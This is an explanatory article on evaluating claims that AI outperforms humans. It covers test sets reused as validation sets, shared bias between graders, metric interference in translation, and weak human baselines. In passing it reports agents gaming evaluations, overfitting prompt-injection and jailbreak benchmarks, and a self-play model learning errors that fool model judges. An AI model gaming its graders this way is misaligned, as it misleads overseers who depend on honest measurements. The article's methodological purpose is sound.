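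The agents had no access to the test labels, but they could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR on the test set each time. Every score helped them decide what to keep and what to try next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set", meaning data that developers use to choose among versions. Part of the test set was harder because it came from different sources than the training data, but the agents received scores on that part too. They also found ways to game the evaluation that none of the authors had predicted.

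The comparison of 0.97 with 0.23 therefore uses a development score. The gap is probably too wide for lucky versions alone to explain, but we can't tell from the test set how much of it is real.

Wen and colleagues ran two further tests that are more informative. In the first, they applied two of the agents' ideas to new datasets, where the task was to judge whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best idea worked on both datasets. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code. Since the settings could change, these scores may still reflect a little selection, but far less than the original 0.97.

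For the second test, Wen and colleagues took an idea that had reached 0.78 on the chat data and tried it with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect their implementation was at fault, since they tried only one simple way of reading the large model's preferences. They may be right, but so far there is no evidence that the idea helps at production scale.

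Their experience also shows that new tasks should come from a different source. Some high-scoring ideas for mathematics and coding relied on quirks of the datasets and still worked on the out-of-distribution test problems, presumably because those problems had the same quirks. Test problems can differ in difficulty or topic and still have the quirks that a system has learned to exploit.

### Separate data for searching, choosing and testing

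The second study, from August 2026, has a better design. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small language models. The faults included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the text being processed). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and each training method they proposed got about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.

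The study used three kinds of test:

| Test | Choices it influenced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five public benchmarks per fault | Every step of the search | Scores rose for all ten faults |
| One benchmark hidden from the agents | Which leading method to test further | The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten faults |
| Petri audit | None | The chosen method beat the untrained model on almost every fault and conversation length |

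In the Petri audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents situations intended to provoke the fault, talks to the model for one, three or five turns, and rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The table gives the hidden-benchmark result for the method that ranked first on the public benchmarks, so the hidden benchmark had no part in selecting it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also report that the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. They measured this partly on the hidden benchmark, which had by then helped to choose the methods, so the audits of the larger models are better evidence.

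The agents' score was designed to discourage overfitting. It was the geometric mean of the shares of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each public benchmark. Because the shares were multiplied together, a method that made no improvement on just one benchmark scored zero overall.

A longer version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows what happened without this protection. One team of agents optimized for a single prompt-injection benchmark. Its method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. Three larger teams each optimized for a different jailbreak benchmark, which tests whether a model resists attempts to trick it into harmful answers. All three raised their score on their own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero.

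The longer version also reports how well the public-benchmark ranking predicted the audit. For two faults, Chen, Wen and Kirchner audited four methods from different places in the ranking, with 100 conversations each. Lower scores are safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
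| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the audited improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. From there to the top, the public scores kept rising, but the audit scores barely moved. Chen, Wen and Kirchner leave open whether this is a plateau or slow progress, because four methods per fault are too few to tell. In a separate run on sycophancy, where the agents had to propose unusual methods, the winner scored higher than the ordinary winner on the public benchmarks but did worse under Petri, where it was only slightly better than the untrained model.

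Tests of the fault itself can also miss damage to other abilities. Instruction-following scores fell after training for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. These methods still passed the study's capability check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also compared the agents with people. They recruited 28 researchers with AI safety experience and gave them up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers submitted 30 training methods covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method outscored the best human one on all seven.

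This comparison used the public benchmarks, which the agents had spent up to two days optimizing for, while the researchers never got to revise their ideas after seeing a score. This especially hurt the researchers' results because a single unimproved benchmark reduced the whole score to zero. As a result, for three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

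The paper doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison, and it points out that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. A rough calculation shows how large this bias, known as the winner's curse, could be. With 150 equally good methods, independent errors, and four benchmarks of 200 questions on which the untrained model gets half right, luck would add about nine percentage points to the winner's score. The real figure is probably lower because every method faced the same questions. For comparison, the winning score for sycophancy was 26.4%.

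The study reports no hidden-benchmark or Petri scores for the human ideas. The good evidence, which comes from tests the agents hadn't optimized for, therefore shows that the agents' methods are better than no treatment, but only the development score shows them beating the researchers' methods. Running the same tests on the human methods would probably have taken little extra work, because Chen, Wen and Kirchner had already trained models with them.

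Another limitation is that the audit's new tasks don't have a clearly independent grader. The agents and the Petri judge are both versions of Claude, and language models also graded some of the public benchmarks. The study's rules reduce the risk this creates, because agents couldn't write the training answers themselves or take them from a stronger model.

Petri is also no longer an independent test when it is used to guide the search. In another experiment in the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and used Petri to choose among more than 50 attempts, so the best attempt's 65% is a development score. The released model scored 72%. When other agents optimized a 32-billion-parameter model for Petri, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0 but failed a check that the model doesn't refuse harmless requests. The best attempt that passed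 all the checks scored 21.6.

### When two graders share a bias

Chen and colleagues' audit includes a short mathematical result about what goes wrong when the second grader resembles the first. Let Q be the target quality and b the bias of the judge used in development, meaning the points it adds for irrelevant features such as length or a plausible tone. Then

development score = Q + b + noise
re-test score = Q + λb + noise

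The number λ (lambda) measures how much of the bias the second grader shares. It is 0 if the second grader's errors are unrelated to b, and 1 if it is the same judge used in the same way. If the noise in the re-test averages out to zero, then on average

measured gain − true gain = λ × (b of the final system − b of the starting system).

The audited gain is wrong by λ times the growth in the judge's bias, b. New tasks can remove the noise but leave this error unchanged. The error tends to grow with optimization, because a change that raises b also raises the development score and so is more likely to be accepted. If every accepted change adds at least δ to b, the re-test overstates the gain by at least λδ per accepted change.

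The same algebra works for a comparison with people, whose outputs nobody has optimized for the judge. Suppose that the system leads people by D points under the development judge and by A points under the second grader, with both scores on the same scale and the luck of selection removed. The true lead is then

(A − λD) / (1 − λ), for λ below 1.

For a system that leads by 10 points under the development judge and 6 under the second grader, the true lead depends heavily on λ:

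| λ | True lead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 |
| 0.25 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −6.0 |

The 6-point lead is an unbiased estimate only when λ is 0, so being smaller than the original 10 doesn't make it a cautious one. The lead disappears once λ reaches A/D, which is 0.6 here.

In practice λ is unknown. A judge from another company doesn't guarantee a low value, because different models can share a bias. The same model may share less of it when given a different prompt. Chen and colleagues point out that λ can only be estimated with a reference whose errors are unrelated to b, such as a program that checks the claimed property, a panel of experts whose agreement is known, or a fixed set of labelled examples. For an open-ended task, the reference usually comes from people.

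In one case from the audit, removing a single biased grader erased an AI system's lead over a baseline engineered by humans. The system, called the Red Queen Gödel Machine, learns to write proofs, and the panel that marks them includes a grader developed alongside it. Without that grader, the system scored 4.03 and the baseline 4.08.

### Metric interference in translation

Some of the clearest measurements of shared bias come from machine translation, because it has many automatic metrics and researchers have long collected human ratings. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term *metric interference* for tuning and evaluating a system with the same or related metrics.

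In their main experiment, a language model produced 20 candidate translations of each sentence, and a metric chose one by comparing each candidate with the others. They tried several metrics in this role, including COMET and BLEURT, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. They then scored the chosen translations with a range of metrics. These are the results for English to Chinese:

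| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | **88.38** | 72.55 | 81.95 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | **74.33** | 81.65 | 39.14 |

Translations selected with COMET get the highest COMET score, and those selected with BLEURT get the highest BLEURT score. The same happened in the other three directions tested, German to English, English to German and Chinese to English. Both sets also improve on CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that works without a reference translation, but each drops by more than four points on BLEU, the word-matching metric.

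These averages don't show which metric is right, so Pombal and colleagues looked at how the scores of individual translations changed. When they switched to a larger translation model, without using a metric to choose translations, COMET and the character-matching metric chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they used COMET to choose, COMET scores rose by almost two points on average even where chrF scores didn't change. Ordinarily, a COMET lead of that size would imply that people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time.

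Choosing with BLEURT shifted COMET's scores in the same direction, though less strongly. The two metrics have similar designs and training data, and their scores for individual translations correlate at 0.75. A developer who tuned on BLEURT and reported COMET would therefore not have a fully independent check, even though COMET played no part in the choice. Pombal and colleagues then compared COMET with human ratings and found a similar distortion, so chrF's penalty for unusual wording does not fully explain the problem.

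In a 2024 translation competition, Tower-v2, a system that used the metric COMET to choose its outputs, came first in all 11 language pairs in the preliminary automatic ranking. The organizers had followed the usual advice to avoid the metric that chose the outputs, and used MetricX and a version of CometKiwi instead. The automatic ranking still favoured Tower-v2, which human judges didn't place first in all 11 pairs.

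The effect was weaker when metrics were used to select training data instead of final outputs. Selecting final outputs leaves less room for other factors to dilute the metric's influence. Pombal and colleagues used each of three metrics to choose 80,000 examples, then trained a model on each set. For English to Chinese, each metric gave the highest score to the model trained on its own selection. In the other three directions, all three metrics gave the highest score to the model trained on CometKiwi's selection.

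### Correcting the score

Pombal and colleagues also tried to repair the affected metric. They trained a statistical model on translations that no metric had chosen, to predict each one's COMET score from its scores on four other metrics. For the system that used COMET to choose its outputs, they replaced the real COMET score with the predicted one. The prediction reflects what COMET would normally give a translation with those other scores, so it should leave out some of the inflation.

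To test the correction, they measured how closely each metric's confidence that one system is better than another matched the confidence from human ratings, with 1 as a perfect match:

| Metric | All system pairs | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| COMET, corrected | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction made almost no difference overall but helped slightly among strong systems. Other choices of inputs and training systems raised the first figure as high as 0.8656, but that was the best of 18 versions compared on the same test data. Replacing COMET with a single alternative metric was no better than keeping COMET. The method can't remove errors that all of the metrics share, because its inputs contain them too.

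### Errors that model judges have in common

Judges built on language models show the same pattern as translation metrics. In another of Pombal and colleagues' experiments, two such judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, each chose among Chinese-to-English translations. When Prometheus chose, its own average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06. InstructScore's rating also improved slightly, from −6.07 to −5.99, but two metrics built for translation fell: COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Selecting with InstructScore gave a similar result. A developer who selected with one judge and checked with the other would have seen both scores improve, despite the declines in COMET and chrF.

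Judges also tend to favour text from their own model family. Pombal and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found this *self-preference*, and Chen and colleagues cite later work in which it persisted even when the judges had objective criteria to follow. If a judge grades essays by people and by a system from its own family, the system may have an advantage even if it was never trained on that judge's score.

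A panel of judges from different families reduces this bias, but it doesn't help with mistakes that all the judges make. In a self-play experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, a model learned from its own judge. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched a hidden answer key stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families and a strict panel of three also accepted many of the wrong answers. The model had apparently learned to write errors that look convincing to language models in general.

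A model judge's record on one task is also weak evidence of how it will do on another. GPT-4o ranked captioning systems almost exactly as human voters did, but that doesn't show that it can judge research. If one model judge scores a system above researchers and a second model judge agrees, the second verdict adds little unless someone has shown that the second judge can recognize good research.

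### Choosing a second grader

The best second grader uses evidence that the first one didn't have. Running the code, comparing the output with a reference answer or taking a physical measurement can catch errors that a judge reading the same text would miss. When only parts of a task can be checked this way, those parts are still worth checking, such as whether a paper's citations exist or its calculations are correct.

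If a model judge is the only practical option, it should have had no role in development, including filtering data and choosing prompts. It should come from a different model family than both the system and the development judge, and ideally have a different kind of training. These steps don't establish that its errors are independent, but each removes an obvious reason for them to be shared.

A second grader that disagrees with the first isn't necessarily right. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, used a version of CometKiwi to choose the best of up to 1,024 translations and compared the results on several other metrics. In two cases, the neural metrics showed steady improvement while word-matching metrics such as BLEU were less favourable:

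- **English to Japanese.** Four bilingual annotators rated 50 passages for each size of model. Selection raised the smallest model's average from 45.7 to 62.2 and the largest model's from 69.4 to 74.6. The neural metrics were right about the improvement.
- **English to Icelandic.** Many of the selected translations mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. BLEU fell for all but the largest model, while every neural metric rose. This time BLEU had detected a real problem.

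Disagreement between automatic graders is a reason to have people rate the outputs. In the Japanese test, the human ratings also allow a direct comparison with human translations. The largest model's selected translations averaged 74.6 and the human reference translations averaged 73.5, but a lead of about one point on 50 passages is too small to show that the system is better.

### Checking the grader against human labels

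Chen and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's agreement with human labels on outputs produced after optimization, because those are the most likely to exploit the judge's weaknesses. For a claim that AI beats people, the sample also needs outputs by people, since a judge can rank outputs correctly within each group and still overrate one group relative to the other. For example, CIDEr ranked machine captioning systems correctly but placed people far too low.

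A judge can agree with people in most comparisons and still reverse the overall result. Suppose that people prefer the system's output to human work in 45% of comparisons. If a judge agrees with them in 85% of comparisons and all of its errors favour the system, it will prefer the system in 60%. A paper should therefore report the judge's errors in each direction, or its average error for each group, as well as its agreement rate.

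If the grader gives numerical scores, the correction is simple. People label m outputs by the system and m by humans on the same scale, and for each output the researcher subtracts the human label from the grader's score. The difference between the two groups' average errors estimates how much the grader favours the system:

corrected lead = measured lead − (average error for the system − average error for people)

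The number of labels depends on how much the errors vary. If their standard deviation is s and the measured lead is L, then estimating the difference in bias to within half the lead, with 95% confidence, takes about

m = 2 × (1.96 s / (L/2))²

outputs from each group. For a one-point lead on a ten-point scale, with s = 1.5, that is 70 outputs by the system and 70 by people. A lead half that size would need about four times as many.

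The same labels can show whether two judges share errors. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 20% of the outputs that people reject. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly accept about 4% of those outputs. If both accept 15%, they share most of their errors, and agreement between them is weak evidence. Some overlap is expected because certain outputs would fool anyone, so it helps to make this comparison separately for easy and difficult cases.

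Once validated, the grader should stay fixed. The developers of MedRSI, a medical system in Chen and colleagues' audit, validated their grader against reference labels that experts had settled, and then froze it. A team that changes the grader's prompt after seeing how it did on the labels needs new labels for the final check, because the old ones are now development data.

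## Checking the human side of the comparison

Even on a fair test with an unbiased grader, a system can beat the human score because that score is too low. The "human performance" in a paper is usually the average score of a particular group working under particular conditions, which can be well below what people can do.

The people may not have been aiming for a high score. The crowdworkers whose captions set the COCO baseline, for example, were describing photographs, not trying to raise CIDEr. People may also have had fewer attempts than the system. Suppose that each attempt at a checkable task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

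1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A system that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so it beats a person who succeeds 40% of the time but gets only one attempt. With ten attempts, the person would succeed 99% of the time. These figures are too high for both because people and systems repeat their mistakes, so real attempts aren't fully independent, but the person would probably still be ahead.

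Selecting outputs by score creates the same imbalance. Weng and colleagues compared the best of 100 papers by CycleResearcher with the average human paper. They had scored 955 human preprints, so they could have given the human papers a similar benefit by splitting them into random groups of 100 and averaging the best score from each group. Feedback also matters, and the human researchers in Anthropic's August 2026 study never got to revise an idea after seeing its score.

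### "Superhuman" language understanding

Between 2018 and 2023, AI systems overtook the human baselines on several well-known tests of language understanding. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks, the human baseline fell to eighth on the leaderboard, and the best systems beat it on six tasks. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, the human baseline fell to 30th.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, by Simone Tedeschi and colleagues, traces where those human scores came from. These are four of the six SuperGLUE tasks that people lost:

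| Task | People | Best of the top five systems | Test questions people answered | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 92.4 | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 96.0 | 500 of 3,000 | $17.00 |
| ReCoRD | 91.7 | 96.4 | 10,000 of 10,000 | $3.60 |
| MultiRC | 81.8 | 89.6 | 166 of 166 | Not stated |

The 3.4-point lead on BoolQ is smaller than the margin of error in the human score. A score of 89% on only 100 questions has a 95% margin of error of about six points either way. The largest leads are on the tasks where pay was lowest or undisclosed, and Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that poor pay may have lowered the human scores. That is plausible, but four tasks are too few to establish it when they differ in so many other ways.

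Some of the official answers were also wrong. One BoolQ question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer is "true". For one MultiRC question, "mass of the object" is marked correct and "the object's mass" is marked incorrect. Careful readers lose points on such questions, while a system trained on thousands of examples with the same quirks can learn to give the expected answer.

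In an earlier study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, keeping only the questions on which all five annotators agreed shifted the comparison by more than three points in people's favour. Part of this shift is automatic, because people tend to do well on questions they agree about. But on some tasks the systems also scored lower on these clear questions than on the full test, which suggests that the systems had learned quirks of the unclear ones.

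The scoring procedure can also lower the human score. For SQuAD1.1, the test's developers measured human performance by scoring one worker's answer against the other workers' answers. Workers answered by highlighting a phrase in the text, so one extra word could prevent an exact match. The developers also advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes. The best system eventually led people by 8.3 points on exact matches, but some of that lead may reflect haste and small differences in highlighting.

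### How viewing conditions change the result

Most reports on visual benchmarks say almost nothing about how people took the test. Kang and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving people the same 960 questions about pictures under four conditions. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The accuracies below come from 100 online participants:

| Time to view the picture | Question first shown | Human accuracy |
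|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the picture | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | After the picture | 75.8% |
| As long as they liked | Before the picture | 81.0% |

Kang and colleagues tested 20 models. Thirteen beat the people who got a glimpse and saw the question afterwards, but only six beat the people who knew the question and took their time. A developer could therefore call seven more of these models "superhuman" by changing only the human test.

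Kang and colleagues recommend the fourth condition as the standard because it is closest to how models take the test, but they warn that scores in this condition don't show the limit of human ability. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, their participants scored only 60.6% even in this condition, while the benchmark's developers had reported 98.95% for people. The two figures come from different question sets and answer formats, but the display probably explains part of the difference. Kang and colleagues fixed the size of the picture, so some details may have been too small to see. For such tasks, they recommend letting people zoom in or describing the human score as limited by the display.

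### Atari and the world records

In Atari video games, the points define success, so the metric itself is sound. The usual human baseline is much less satisfactory. Researchers report a *human-normalized score*:

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human score − random player's score) × 100%

The human score comes from a professional games tester in a 2015 DeepMind paper. The tester had two hours of play, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). DeepMind (2020) announced that its system Agent57 had beaten this baseline on all 57 games in the standard set.

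In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde replaced the tester's scores with human world records for 58 games. On a scale where 100% is the tester's score, the median world record is about 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, had a median of about 200% on that scale, which sounds like twice human ability, but 4.2% when measured against the records. It beat the record in two games.

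The tester was at least a decent player by ordinary standards. In the game Bank Heist, the tester scored 753, while participants in a user study for *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) averaged about 269. An agent that scores 500 would therefore beat the participants' average but fall short of the tester's score.

World records are a demanding and somewhat unfair baseline. Each is the best result from many attempts by many players, and some took hours of play, while researchers usually stop an agent after 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues tested how much the time limit matters by retraining Rainbow under stricter rules and then removing the limit. Its median score rose only from 2.61% to 2.83% of the record, although it beat the record in three games instead of one.

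The training reward also held the agents back, because it differed slightly from the game score. To make training stable, developers had limited each reward to between −1 and 1, so a strike in the bowling game was worth no more than a single pin. The agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time.

Agents have improved a lot since then, but they still don't beat the records overall. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) counts the games in which an agent reaches or beats the record. A 2023 agent called LBC has the highest count on the leaderboard of Papers With Code 2's *Video Games on Atari-57*, with 24 of 57. LBC averages 11,236% on the tester's scale, but 76.67% against the records, on a measure that limits how much any one game can contribute.

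*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) proposed using the records to test superhuman claims, but researchers still use the old baseline. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), for example, normalizes its results by the 2015 tester's scores. This is harmless for comparing agents, but describing a score above 100% as superhuman is misleading.

Language models have not caught up with expert players either, at least in speedrunning, where people compete to finish a game as fast as possible. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026) compared AI agents with human records in nine games, and no agent matched a record. The closest took 18% longer than the record on a level of a simple platform game. In the opening of Pokémon, the best agent that played live, running Claude Opus 5, took about 160,000 frames, while the human record is about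 40,000. The agents that practised offline usually had 200 rounds to revise a run, whereas speedrunners have spent decades on some of these games. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may already be smaller.

### How a guess can beat a reviewer

A human score can also look bad because of how researchers calculate it. Weng and colleagues reported that CycleReviewer, the model they used to grade papers, predicted paper scores with 26.89% less absolute error than individual human reviewers. Their results table gives average errors of 0.92 for the model and 1.16 for the reviewers, a reduction of 20.7%. This discrepancy is a smaller problem than what the comparison measures.

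Nobody knows a paper's true quality, so Weng and colleagues picked one reviewer of each paper at random and compared that reviewer's score with the average of the others. They compared CycleReviewer's score with the same kind of average.

Suppose that a reviewer's score is the paper's true quality plus random noise. Let V be the variance of true quality across papers, s² the variance of the noise, and n the number of reviewers per paper. If the reviewers' noise is independent, the average of the other n − 1 reviewers misses the true quality by s²/(n − 1), measured as a squared error. The reviewer's own noise adds to this, so the reviewer's expected squared error is

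s² + s²/(n − 1).

Now take someone who reads nothing and gives every paper the overall average score. That person's expected squared error is

V + s²/(n − 1).

The person who reads nothing therefore beats the reviewer whenever V is smaller than s², that is, whenever papers differ from one another less than reviewers differ over the same paper.

Weng and colleagues report average squared errors of 2.34 for reviewers and 1.43 for CycleReviewer. Their data contain slightly more than three reviews per paper. With n = 3, the reviewers' error is 1.5s², so s² = 1.56 and s²/(n − 1) = 0.78. The variance of a paper's average score is then V + s²/3, or V + 0.52. The error of the constant guess is 0.26 higher, or V + 0.78.

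ICLR publishes its review scores, so anyone can calculate how widely the papers' averages vary and look up the result:

| Standard deviation of papers' average scores | Error of a constant guess | Error of a reviewer who hedges |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| 1.2 | 1.70 | 1.36 |
| 1.4 | 2.22 | 1.53 |
| 1.6 | 2.82 | 1.66 |

The constant guess beats the human reviewers if the standard deviation is below about 1.44, and also beats CycleReviewer if it is below about 1.08. At 1.2, the constant guess would achieve about 70% of CycleReviewer's improvement over the reviewers, with no need to read the papers. Weng and colleagues leave this baseline out of their results table, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the improvement required judging the papers.

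The last column is for a reviewer who reads the paper, forms the usual opinion, and then moves the score towards the overall average. The best compromise gives the reviewer's opinion a weight of V/(V + s²) and the overall average the rest, which leaves an error of

V s²/(V + s²) + s²/(n − 1).

At a standard deviation of 1.2, this reviewer's error would be 1.36, slightly lower than CycleReviewer's, even though the reviewer would know no more about the paper than before. Real reviewers are there to give their own opinion, so they don't hedge like this, whereas Weng and colleagues trained CycleReviewer to predict scores.

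CycleReviewer had another advantage because it averaged the scores of several simulated reviewers. On the same assumptions, the average of two human reviewers would have an error of 1.56/2 + 0.78 = 1.56, and the average of three would have an error of 1.30. CycleReviewer's error of 1.43 falls between them, which is a respectable result, but it supports the narrower claim that the model predicts the consensus about as well as the average of two or three human reviewers.

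A measure that doesn't reward hedging gives a different result. Individual reviewers correctly predicted whether a paper would be accepted or rejected 75.40% of the time, compared with 74.24% for CycleReviewer, though the reviewers had some advantage because their own scores influenced the decisions. Researchers can avoid rewarding hedging by testing how well reviewers and models rank papers, because a constant guess can't rank anything. If they use squared or absolute error, they should report the error of a constant guess and compare the model with a panel of people as well as with one reviewer.

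### Building a better human baseline

Machine learning researchers conventionally consider a problem solved once the best system, working alone, beats a human baseline. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) attributes this description to Kevin Wei and colleagues. In 2025, Wei's team published a checklist for human baselines, covering them from design and recruitment through to analysis and documentation. The team used it to review 115 baselines and found shortcomings in how researchers had designed and reported them.

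Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, a report should state how many people took part in the human test, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and what time and resources they had. It should also describe any differences between the human test and the AI test, or explain why there is no human baseline.

**A claim that AI beats humans should specify which humans.** *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that human baselines can give the false impression that there is a standard human ability, and compares AI with different human groups instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That is a reasonable baseline for general abilities, but beating it wouldn't support a claim that AI writes better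 research papers than scientists do.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people the same instructions, examples, answer format and external tools as the system. Researchers should also give both the same questions and score them by the same rules. In an extension of their experiment, Kang and colleagues found that human accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower when people chose from the original set of answers, usually more than two, than when they chose between two.

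**People need a reason to do well.** *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes its human baseline in unusual detail. The study recruited 424 experienced fact-checkers, paid them £15 an hour, and excluded four who failed attention checks. Participants answered an average of 18 questions in about 53 minutes. They could search the internet and use AI tools, but not rely on AI alone, so the result measures people with AI assistance. Fair pay and attention checks discourage careless work, but a bonus for high scores would give people more reason to keep improving their answers.

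**Equal attempts, feedback and practice.** If the system can submit many versions and see their scores, people should be able to do the same. Researchers can also report scores after each attempt, which separates initial skill from learning. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou) does this for a board game, following models over ten playthroughs. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially. Comparing a model's tenth game with a person's first would have given the model credit for practice the person didn't have.

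Researchers can let people optimize the metric by explaining the scoring formula, giving them access to the scorer, and paying them for raising the score. If the system's lead comes from a loophole that people can also find, the lead should shrink. This makes the contest fairer but doesn't make the metric valid. People who optimized CIDEr, a metric for image captions, would probably write blander captions, and the comparison would still only measure who was better at raising CIDEr.

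Tedeschi and colleagues recommend releasing each person's answers, so that others can apply a different scoring rule or compare the system with the best participant as well as the average. For example, the individual review scores in Weng and colleagues' data are enough to calculate the error of a panel or of guessing the same score every time.

### When matched conditions understate the machine

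Matching attempts and time can also be unfair to the system. In practice, users can let a program make many attempts or run overnight. If a hundred attempts by a system cost less than one by a person, comparing one attempt each leaves out much of the reason to use the system.

The objection is right about claims of usefulness, and researchers can meet it by matching cost or time instead of the number of attempts. To match cost, they need to report what the system's score cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, for example, reports a score of 62.7% on a benchmark of purpose-built games, at a cost of $26,000. At $23.75 an hour, the highest rate SuperGLUE paid its workers, that would buy almost 1,100 hours of human work. An equal-cost comparison would show what people could achieve in that time. A claim about skill still needs matched attempts, so a paper that makes both kinds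 of claim should report both comparisons.

Extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. When a task has a sound checker that can identify it, the machine's advantage is real. On an open-ended task, the developers have to choose an attempt using a score that may be wrong, as Weng and colleagues did with CycleResearcher's papers.

The practical choice is often whether people should work with the system or without it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that researchers should directly test people and AI working together, because a system's results when working alone can be a poor guide to how much it helps. They cite research in which making a system more accurate could make the team less useful, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong. They also cite a study of evidence appraisal in which people and AI together did better than either alone.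 Beating people on a benchmark is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be useful to them.

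## Running a blind human evaluation

The usual way to check whether a high score on an open-ended task is deserved is to have people judge the outputs without telling them which came from the system. The result depends on who the judges are and what they see. Machine translation researchers have compared systems with people for years, and several claims that systems had caught up failed once someone changed the judges or how they worked.

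### Human parity in translation

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of the system's translations and of human ones. Bilingual crowdworkers rated the translations one sentence at a time, and the system met this definition.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk re-tested the system the same year, with professional translators as judges. The translators compared its output with a human translation, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole documents, and chose the one that better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese:

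| What the judges saw | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences (208 judgements) | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Whole documents (200 judgements) | 52% | 37% | 11% |

The machine's lead on single sentences could easily be due to chance, but the human lead on whole documents was statistically significant. A system can translate every sentence acceptably and still call the same company by two different names, and only someone who reads the whole article will notice.

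Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that half of the "Chinese" sentences in the test set had originally been written in English, so the system was translating text that was already a translation, which tends to be simpler. People did better than the system on sentences originally written in Chinese. Professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at distinguishing human translations from machine ones.

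Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the judges on a larger scale in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They took translations from the 2020 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where crowdworkers had rated the Chinese-to-English systems and a mix of researchers and translators had rated the English-to-German ones. Those raters scored some systems above some of the human translations. Freitag and colleagues then had professional translators read the translations in context and mark every error, with most minor errors counting as one penalty point and major ones as five. For English to German, the three human translations averaged between 0.75 and 1.41 points per sentence, and the best system averaged 2.02. For Chinese to English, the two human translations averaged 3.43 and 3.62, and the best system averaged 5.03.

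The competition's original ratings correlated poorly with the professionals' error counts. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowdworkers did, so a cheap human evaluation can be worse than using automatic metrics alone.

Better judging can still support a claim that AI matches people. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), Toral re-examined claims from the 2019 competition for three translation directions, using evaluators with better translation skills and giving them more context. He rejected every claim except the one that systems had matched human translators from English to German.

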